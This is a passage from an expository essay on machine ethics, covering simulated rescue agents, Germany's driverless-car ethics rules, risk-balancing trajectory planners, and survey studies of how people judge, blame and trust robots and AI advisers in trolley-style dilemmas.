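| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

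Loyalty to John did not lead to fewer rescues overall. The dutiful agent rescued an average of 1.54 people per map, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent. In the other version, where hazardous squares took six units of time to enter instead of one, the dutiful agent rescued more people than any other agent. It also saved John 81.2% of the time, while the rate for the amoral agent, which kept driving through hazards, fell to 72.6% as a result.

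A utilitarian should be glad to learn this and install the dutiful program. The agent called utilitarian did badly largely because it was short-sighted. It scored each situation with

$$U = 100 \times \text{rescued} + 50 \times \text{carrying} - 100 \times \text{dead} - \text{hazard exposure} - \text{time}$$

and compared the present with the moment after it picked up the next person. A safe detour of five squares would therefore add 50 points and subtract 5. If John died later because of the detour, the 100 points for his death would not enter the comparison. The study is good evidence against this decision method, but a utilitarian planner that looked further ahead might have done as well as the dutiful agent or better.

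The first version also shows that a constraint can make outcomes worse. Hazardous squares did not slow the agents down, but agents that avoided them and put John first lost him on about 19% of the maps, while the amoral agent never lost him. The rule might justify these losses if it kept rescued people out of a fire, but if it only kept the vehicle clean, a utilitarian would be right to call it rule worship.

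### Germany's rules for driverless cars

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by Germany's transport minister, addressed some of these questions for real cars in 20 rules. Cars must accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people. In an unavoidable accident, they must not choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The rules also prohibit offsetting victims against one another, but allow that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable".

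The last two provisions seem to conflict, since a program that reduces the number of injuries will sometimes hit one person instead of five. The commission had to take account of a 2006 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which held that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane carrying innocent passengers to save people on the ground. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich, a commission member explains that the cases differ because the plane's passengers are identifiable, while a car's programmers do not know who the victims will be.

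The commission's report compares programming to minimise casualties to compulsory vaccination. A vaccine may harm a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and everyone's risk falls. The programming could be justified in the same way if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. It would then have been in everyone's interests, including those of the people it later harmed.

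That condition is hard to meet. Suppose everyone starts with a risk of 10 in a million, and the cars learn to steer away from groups. The risk might fall to 4 for people who travel together but rise to 12 for cyclists who ride alone. Total casualties could fall a lot, but the program would not be in the cyclists' interests, and the vaccination argument would not justify it.

The argument also resembles the case for Harris's organ lottery, which reduces everyone's risk before anyone knows who will fall ill. The commission refused to go that far, holding that nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves for others. Its rules forbid those who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who are uninvolved, and the healthy patient is clearly uninvolved. But the commission could not agree about cases where several people are already in danger and the only question is how many to save, and it recommended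 further study.

It did not require a car to put either its passengers or other people first. Its members thought the state should not oblige passengers to die for others, but they did not let passengers transfer their risk to bystanders. They also concluded that a care robot may lay out a patient's medicines but must not force the patient to take them. Since 2021, German law has required driverless cars to give human life the highest priority and not to weigh lives by personal characteristics.

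### Spreading risk on the road

Cars constantly affect how much risk each road user bears, even though they very rarely have to choose whom to hit. When a car overtakes a cyclist, a wider gap protects the cyclist but may bring the car closer to oncoming traffic. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that makes this trade-off explicitly. It generates many possible paths and estimates each road user's risk on every path by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would do.

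The planner then adds up several penalties. These include the average risk, which is the utilitarian part, and the average difference in risk between road users, which favours equality. Another depends on the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and follows Rawls's concern for the worst-off. The planner also gives somewhat less weight to people who are responsible for the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule, but never ignores them. It rules out paths above a maximum acceptable risk unless no better kind of path exists, so this limit works as a side constraint with a fallback.

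These principles can conflict. The table uses invented risks per million for a passenger and a cyclist, and leaves out the other costs.

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Average | Difference | Average plus difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | **1** | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Moderate gap | 2 | 6 | **4** | 4 | 8 |
| Wide swerve | 7 | 7 | 7 | **0** | **7** |

A planner that protects only its passenger picks the close pass, and a utilitarian planner picks the moderate gap. A planner that gives equal weight to average risk and equality picks the wide swerve, although the moderate gap would be safer for both the passenger and the cyclist. Philosophers know this problem as the levelling-down objection to equality. The designers could avoid it by ruling out any path that is worse for everyone than another.

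Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, with equal weights for its principles, and compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk. They left the responsibility principle out of the test because the simulated road users did not react to the car. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the car's own risks were similar under both planners, but other road users' risks were much lower under the ethical planner, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. The simulated accidents mostly fitted this pattern, although pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much total harm under both planners, perhaps because there were so few accidents.

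Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. Another driver may not have noticed the car in her blind spot, and a cyclist will be hurt far worse in a collision than the car's passengers. Their own planner estimates the risks of both the car and other road users, taking into account how well others can predict what the car will do. It can minimise the car's own risk (egoistic), everyone else's (altruistic) or the average of the two (collective).

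In 683 simulated scenarios, the collective car took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than the egoistic one, and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. It was not always more cautious. It merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, but avoided the gap when they could not.

The altruistic car had the worst overall results because it put so much risk on its own occupants. A utilitarian would call this a mistake, since the people inside the car count as much as the people outside it.

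## What people expect of robots that face moral trade-offs

Some objections to utilitarian robots rely on common intuitions, such as that it would be wrong for a hospital robot to kill one patient to save five. Philosophers have mostly tested these intuitions on human agents, such as surgeons and bystanders, and people may hold machines to a different standard. To find out, psychologists give people the same story with either a human or a robot in it and compare their answers.

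### Four questions about one robot

Suppose Ben's daughter hears about a care robot that can slip a calming drug into a resident's tea. She may predict that it would drug her father, because she thinks robots simply calculate. She may also believe that it shouldn't drug him. If it did, she might blame the manufacturer rather than the robot. Afterwards she might not trust the robot even to remind him about lunch.

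Researchers can measure what people predict a robot will do, what they think it should do, how much they blame it or how much they trust it. These are separate, and a study of one may show little about the others. The word "expect" is often ambiguous between the first two. "People expect robots to be utilitarian" may mean that people predict utilitarian choices or that they demand them, and an engineer has much less reason to act on a prediction than on a demand.

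### One miner or four

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reported the first comparison of this kind, from two online experiments with 316 people. In its version of the trolley problem, a train in a coal mine has lost its brakes and will kill the four miners on board unless either a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" switches it to a side track, where it will kill one miner who is wearing headphones.

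Malle and colleagues reported that people more strongly expected the robot than the repairman to sacrifice the one miner, and blamed it more if it did not. The researchers asked what was permissible, what was wrong and how much blame the agent deserved, so "expected" here means that people thought the agent should make the sacrifice, not that they predicted it would. Most people thought the repairman was also allowed to make the sacrifice, but they blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing.

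The finding about what a robot should do has not held up well. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) went back to data from 127 people in the first experiment. Of these, 73.5% thought the sacrifice was permissible for the robot and 65.4% thought so for the repairman. If people judged the two alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large 36% of the time (p = 0.36), which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Later American replications by members of the same group found no difference between what people permitted robots and humans to do.

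Komatsu and colleagues also gave the original story to Japanese adults and received 503 usable responses. They then tested a more gruesome version on Japanese students and American adults. In this version, the agent can stop the train by opening a chute, but a worker will fall through it and die. After exclusions, they analysed the answers of 712 Japanese and 422 Americans.

| Story and country | Permissible for the robot | Permissible for the human |
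|---|---|---|
| Switch, United States (2015 data) | 73.5% | 65.4% |
| Switch, Japan | 64.7% | 54.8% |
| Chute, United States | 54.8% | 56.8% |
| Chute, Japan | 50.6% | 39.7% |

The Japanese participants gave the robot more permission than the human in both stories. The Americans did not clearly do so in either.

The difference in blame has held up better. Participants rated blame on a slider, and their average ratings for the chute story across both countries were as follows.

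| What the agent did | Blame for the human | Blame for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrificed the one worker | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Did nothing | 14.3 | 23.7 |

People blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing, but blamed the two about equally for making the sacrifice. They still blamed the robot far more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing, so an engineer who wanted only to avoid blame would build a robot that left the chute closed.

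The American sample alone would not have shown a significant difference over inaction, although earlier American data with the same story did. The gap also depends on whom the researchers counted. Among the people who read about a robot, 25.1% of the Americans and 18.7% of the Japanese wrote that it was not a proper target of moral judgement, or blamed its designers instead. Komatsu and colleagues excluded these people, which shrank the robot group but not the human one. If all of them had given the robot a score of zero, its average for inaction would have been about 18.6, still higher than the human's 14.3, but the gap would have been less than half as large.

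According to *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026), thirteen studies published by Malle and colleagues in 2025 showed that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in moral dilemmas but blame humans less for doing nothing. One explanation is that people can easily imagine being unable to bring themselves to kill someone, so they forgive a person who freezes. They find it harder to imagine a robot's reasons. After ten years of research, the claim that people demand utilitarian choices from robots has narrowed to the claim that people blame robots more than humans for doing nothing.

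### The engineers behind the robot

Some of the people Komatsu and colleagues excluded had blamed the robot's designers. Chen and Xie asked about the designers directly. In August 2025 they gave each of 1,002 American adults one of four versions of the switch story and asked whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen.

| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should be done |
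|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot "programmed by the company's engineers" | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming the robot to do it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Every robot has programmers, so the second and third rows could describe the same machine. Approval was about nine or ten percentage points lower when the story mentioned the engineers, but a majority still approved in every version.

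The four groups differed significantly overall on both questions, but several comparisons between pairs of groups were very close to the 0.05 threshold. On permissibility, the p-value was 0.029 for the plain robot against the programmed robot and 0.053 for the plain robot against the engineers. Comparing the repairman with the same two groups gave 0.027 and 0.050. Each group had about 250 people, so the 0.029 could have risen above 0.05 if three people had answered differently.

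On what should be done, the evidence that the programmed robot and the engineers are judged differently is stronger when they are compared with the plain robot (p = 0.008 and 0.001, respectively) than with the repairman (p = 0.233 and 0.058). Testing many pairs also makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. A strict correction for these ten comparisons, which include the repairman against the plain robot on each question, would require a p-value below 0.005, and only the difference between the plain robot and the engineers on the "should" question would meet it. The study is fairly good evidence that people judge engineers more strictly than a robot whose engineers go unmentioned, but not that they judge engineers more strictly than the repairman.

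Participants also explained their answers, and Chen and Xie used a language model to classify the explanations. It labelled 72.7% of them as utilitarian when the story was about the plain robot and 60.6% when it was about the engineers. For the plain robot, 7.6% of participants objected to a robot making such a decision at all, compared with 12.4% for the programmed one. Chen and Xie treat this analysis as exploratory.

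They offer two explanations for the effect. Programming a robot turns one tragic choice into a rule for every future case, which may trouble people more than the choice itself. Or people may object to handing the decision to a machine, whatever it decides. If the rule is what troubles these participants, they disagree with Germany's ethics commission, which found a general program to reduce injuries easier to justify than a choice between identifiable victims.

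Chen and Xie describe the stricter answers as more deontological, but a consequentialist can also judge the engineers differently from the robot. The robot's act affects one train, while the engineers' act affects every mine where the robot works, including those where its sensors fail. Suppose a share $q$ of its alarms are genuine. Diverting the train saves a net three lives if the alarm is genuine and kills one person for nothing if it is false. The program does more good than harm only if

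$$3q - (1 - q) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \tfrac{1}{4}$$

Diverting the train is the best act whenever the four miners really are in danger, but if only a fifth of the alarms are genuine, the engineers act wrongly by installing the program. Participants who doubted the sensors could therefore have approved of the robot's act and disapproved of the engineers' decision, even if they cared only about lives. Their yes-or-no answers don't show whether they reasoned this way.

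Some participants also distinguished between what is permissible and what should be done. Of the 1,002 participants, 89 thought diverting the train was impermissible but should be done, and 43 thought it was permissible but should not be done. The 89 may have felt that the rule against killing still applied but that saving four lives outweighed it. Researchers who asked only one of the questions and inferred the answer to the other would misclassify some people's views.

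### Trust in advisers who count lives

A person can approve of a choice and still distrust whoever recommends it. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 people in Britain. Most of the studies were about advisers who recommend what someone else should do.

In the first study, 1,008 people read two dilemmas and saw advice on each from either humans or AI systems. One adviser recommended killing one person for the greater good, and the other said that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences. In some dilemmas the death was a side effect of saving people, such as by redirecting poisonous gas away from a room full of patients. In others it was the means of saving them, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers don't find a group in hiding. Before seeing the advice, 70.3% of participants favoured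 the sacrifice when the death was a side effect, and 42.3% favoured it when the death was the means.

People trusted the AI advisers less than human advisers who gave the same advice, and would blame a person more for following the AI's advice. They trusted advisers who agreed with them, but when Myers and Everett adjusted for agreement, people still trusted advisers who recommended the sacrifice less than those who rejected it. This was true of human and AI advisers in both kinds of dilemma. Even when people agreed with an AI adviser, they were less confident that they would agree with it on another problem than they were with a human adviser.

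The second study, with 1,030 people, compared killing for the greater good with impartial helping, the utilitarian principle that we should help whoever benefits most, even strangers. In one story, a woman can spend a week building houses for people in need or keep her lonely, housebound mother company. In stories of this type, 21.9% favoured the impartial choice, compared with 45% who favoured killing one person as a means of saving others. People again trusted the utilitarian advisers less. But for impartial helping, the gap in trust disappeared after the adjustment for agreement, so people seem to have distrusted those advisers simply because they thought the advice was bad.

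This result is more relevant to a care robot, which is far more likely to advise Ben's daughter about her weekends than to recommend killing someone. If the robot told her to skip her Sunday visit and work at a food bank, she would probably trust it less, but mainly because she thought that advice was wrong.

For killing, the distrust remained after the adjustment and was stronger towards human advisers than towards AI. Myers and Everett suggest that people already expected AI to be utilitarian. Participants were indeed more surprised when an AI rejected the utilitarian option than when a human did. An AI adviser might therefore be useful for raising options that a person would be embarrassed to mention.

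The last two studies tested this prediction more directly. The larger one had 377 participants. In its scenario, a gunman tells James to kill one colleague or a bomb will kill five others. One adviser always said James should do it, and another always said he should not. A third said no when five people were at risk but yes when 1,000 were. The fourth switched from no to yes only when the scenario named Julie instead of James, a difference that would be hard to defend as a reason.

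Participants then learned that at least one adviser was an AI and guessed which. The most popular guess, at 48.5%, was the adviser who always recommended killing, about twice the rate expected by chance. The adviser who always refused was the most popular choice for the human, at 38.2%. People trusted this adviser most and the one who switched for Julie least. The adviser who responded to the larger number was not clearly more trusted than the one who always recommended killing, so a willingness to sacrifice someone seems to have reduced trust even when 1,000 lives were at stake.

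People's predictions about AI may also be wrong. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes research in which large language models consistently favoured inaction over action in moral dilemmas. In the story about James, such a model would resemble the adviser people most often took for the human.

Trust also depends on how a machine delivers its advice. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people trusted an AI adviser more when its communication style suited the seriousness of the situation. So a care robot that discusses Ben's medication in the cheerful tone it uses for bingo may lose his daughter's trust, whichever moral theory it follows.

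### Who deserves to be rescued

In the mine dilemma, the robot has to act to make the utilitarian choice, so wanting it to save more lives is hard to distinguish from wanting it to do something. Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, removed the option of doing nothing. A rescuer had to save either one innocent victim of an accident or the two people who caused it. The study included eight experiments with 3,752 people and a web survey of about 19,000.

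In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (Laakasuo, 2023), people judged a robot more favourably when it saved one innocent victim than when it saved two people who were at fault. When everyone was equally culpable, they preferred the robot to save the two. In the version set at sea, where two drunk people had caused the emergency, participants accepted either choice from a human lifeguard but condemned the robot for saving the two. People apparently wanted the robot to consider who was at fault before it counted lives.

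A classical utilitarian would save the two, since being drunk does not reduce the happiness in a person's life. She could argue that rescuing the innocent first would discourage people from drinking on boats, but probably few drinkers would know the robot's priorities.

Kneer and Viehoff (2025) also found people less utilitarian about machines than about humans when resources are scarce. As Chen and Xie report, people were more likely to say that an AI system should choose fairness over the greatest total welfare than to say that a human should. Suppose the care robot has one free hour a day, which would help Anna slightly more than Ben. A robot that maximised welfare would spend it with Anna every day, while a fair one might alternate. These results suggest that people would more readily accept a nurse always choosing Anna than a robot doing so.

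In medicine, people are often stricter with machines than with humans. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 people, who judged end-of-life decisions by AI more harshly than the same decisions by doctors. This was partly because they thought the AI was less competent and less able to explain itself. Engineers could in principle address both complaints without changing the robot's ethics.

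Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, proposed the simpler explanation that people dislike machines making moral decisions at all, at least partly because machines seem to lack a mind that can think and feel. Some of Chen and Xie's participants said that no robot should decide who dies, which fits this explanation. But a general dislike would apply equally to every moral decision, and Laakasuo points out that people's dislike does not. People accept a human nurse forcibly medicating a patient but not a robot nurse doing the same, yet they accept either one disobeying an order that would violate the patient's autonomy.

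### Why the results conflict

No single rule, such as "people want robots to be utilitarian" or "people judge robots more harshly", fits all of these studies. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) fits neither rule. It examined accidents and other interactions between people and autonomous machines, and found that participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, regardless of whether that was the human or the machine.

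Some of the disagreement probably comes from the scenarios. When most people already favour the sacrifice, as with the switch, they have little room to favour it more for a robot. Kneer and Viehoff suggest that this is why studies of such cases find little difference between robots and humans. But in cases where the victim's death is the means of saving the others, Chu and Liu (2023; also summarised by Chen and Xie) found that more participants thought a robot should make the sacrifice than thought a human should.

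How capable a machine seems also affects how people judge it. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) builds on more than 80 randomised experiments in which people judged machines by outcomes and humans more by their intentions. The difference narrows when a machine seems better able to plan and act for itself. A participant who imagines a talking android may therefore judge it much as she would judge a repairman, while one who imagines a warehouse arm may consider only the number of deaths.

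Small changes in wording can greatly affect how people judge an action. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* tested stories in which an action has a good or a bad side effect. In the original stories, people saw a human as more responsible for bad effects than for good ones, and as having acted more intentionally when the effect was bad. After the researchers removed words that describe mental states and clarified the question about responsibility, people attributed more intention and praise to good effects, for both humans and robots.

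The mine story uses many such words. The robot "recognizes" that the train will crash and "must decide" what to do. If the story were rewritten so that a controller received a signal and left the switch in position, readers might blame the manufacturer and not the robot. Neither description is false, and engineers use both, so it is unclear which result would show them what people really think.

Results also differ with translation and sampling. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes an earlier Japanese study by Komatsu, which found that neither the type of agent nor the choice between action and inaction affected how wrong people thought the behaviour was. The later Japanese experiments, which used a closely matched translation and a larger sample, found more blame for a robot that failed to act. They are probably the better guide, but they also used a single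 kind of emergency that hardly anyone has faced.

### Cars that people approve of but don't want to ride in

People's moral judgments can also conflict with what they want for themselves. In 2016 the psychologists Jean-François Bonnefon and Azim Shariff and the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan asked people about driverless cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of others. *Driving on autopilot*, Science in the Classroom's annotated version of their paper, reports that participants strongly agreed that this would be the more moral choice. In the first study, 76% of the 182 participants agreed. But participants preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers.

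This isn't necessarily hypocrisy. A person can consistently believe that a harm-minimising car does the right thing and admit that she would rather not be the one it sacrifices. She might vote to make all cars minimise harm, yet buy one that protects her as long as the law allows it. Similarly, Anna and Ruth could each prefer a loyal robot but do better if both agreed to share.

A manufacturer would build a different car depending on which question it asks. If it asks which car is more moral, it will build the harm-minimising one and may find that nobody buys it. Asking which car people want to ride in will tell it about demand, but it should not advertise the result as the public's view of ethics.

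### From "people reject it" to "do not build it"

Opponents of utilitarian robots sometimes use public opinion in a short argument:

1. Most people think it would be wrong for a robot to sacrifice one person to save several.
2. If most people think it would be wrong for a robot to do something, nobody should build a robot that does it.
3. So nobody should build a robot that sacrifices one person to save several.

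The surveys do not support the first premise as it stands. In the switch story, a majority approved of the sacrifice in all four of Chen and Xie's versions, including those that mentioned the engineers. Opinion on the chute was more evenly divided, but 54.8% of American and 50.6% of Japanese participants thought the sacrifice was permissible for the robot. The premise is probably true of some cases, such as killing a hospital patient for his organs, so its defenders need to say which acts they mean and test those.

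The meaning of people's answers also depends on which of the four questions they were asked. Many of Myers and Everett's participants distrusted AI advisers even when they agreed with the advice, so a low trust score does not mean that people think the robot acts wrongly. Similarly, people who predict that a robot will be utilitarian may or may not object to it.

One possible reason to accept the second premise is that widespread agreement is evidence of what is right. If thousands of people independently condemn an act, they may have noticed something that the designers missed. This argument has some force when people give the same answer however the question is asked, but very little when approval of a robot falls by nine points because the story mentions that somebody programmed it. Mentioning the engineers does not change how wrong the robot's act is. Chen and Xie acknowledge that such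 data cannot establish moral truths.

Anyone who treats majority opinion as evidence must also do so when the majority disagrees with them. A deontologist who thinks the robot should leave the switch alone would have to count the 71% who approved as evidence against her view. She is more likely to say they are mistaken. That is reasonable, but a utilitarian can then say the same about the people who reject utilitarian robots.

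A different, democratic reason is that people who will live with a machine that might kill them should have a say in how it works, even if they are wrong about ethics. This is a better argument, but online surveys are a poor way to give people that say. The participants read a short story about a mine and answered in a few minutes, without hearing any arguments or facing any risk from the result. A regulator could hold public hearings instead. In a care home, the designers could ask Anna, Ben and the nurses, whose opinions matter more here than those of many strangers.

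The utilitarian has a reason of her own to care about surveys, which is that distrust has consequences. A robot does no good if families refuse to use it. Suppose a utilitarian adviser would do 10 units of good for each family that used it, and one that followed familiar rules would do 8. If 60% of families would use the utilitarian adviser and 90% the other, the average benefits per family are

$$0.6 \times 10 = 6 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$$

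A utilitarian should therefore sell the adviser that follows the rules, even if she disagrees with the families who distrust the other one. A doctor may likewise disagree with a patient who refuses a bitter medicine and takes a weaker one instead.

On this view, public distrust counts against a design but does not rule it out. If the company could explain the utilitarian adviser well enough to raise its use from 60% to 75%, its benefit would be 7.5 and it would be the better product. None of the surveys provides these percentages, because participants gave ratings and did not choose whether to live with the machine. To measure them, a company would need trials in which families could switch the adviser off.

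Counting distrust in this way gives weight to people's prejudices. Suppose some families would trust the care robot more if it attended to residents of their own nationality first. Their distrust of an impartial robot also reduces its use, so a utilitarian must count it too. She can answer that favouritism harms the neglected residents and encourages prejudice, and she will usually find that these harms are greater. But she has to do the calculation, whereas someone who believes in a right to equal treatment can refuse the families' request immediately.

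The same difficulty affects the hospital robot. One utilitarian reason against killing the sixth patient was that people would avoid hospitals. If the public came to accept such killings, perhaps after years of reassuring publicity, fewer people would avoid hospitals and this reason would weaken. Critics of utilitarianism think the patient's claim to his own organs should not depend on how the public feels about robots.
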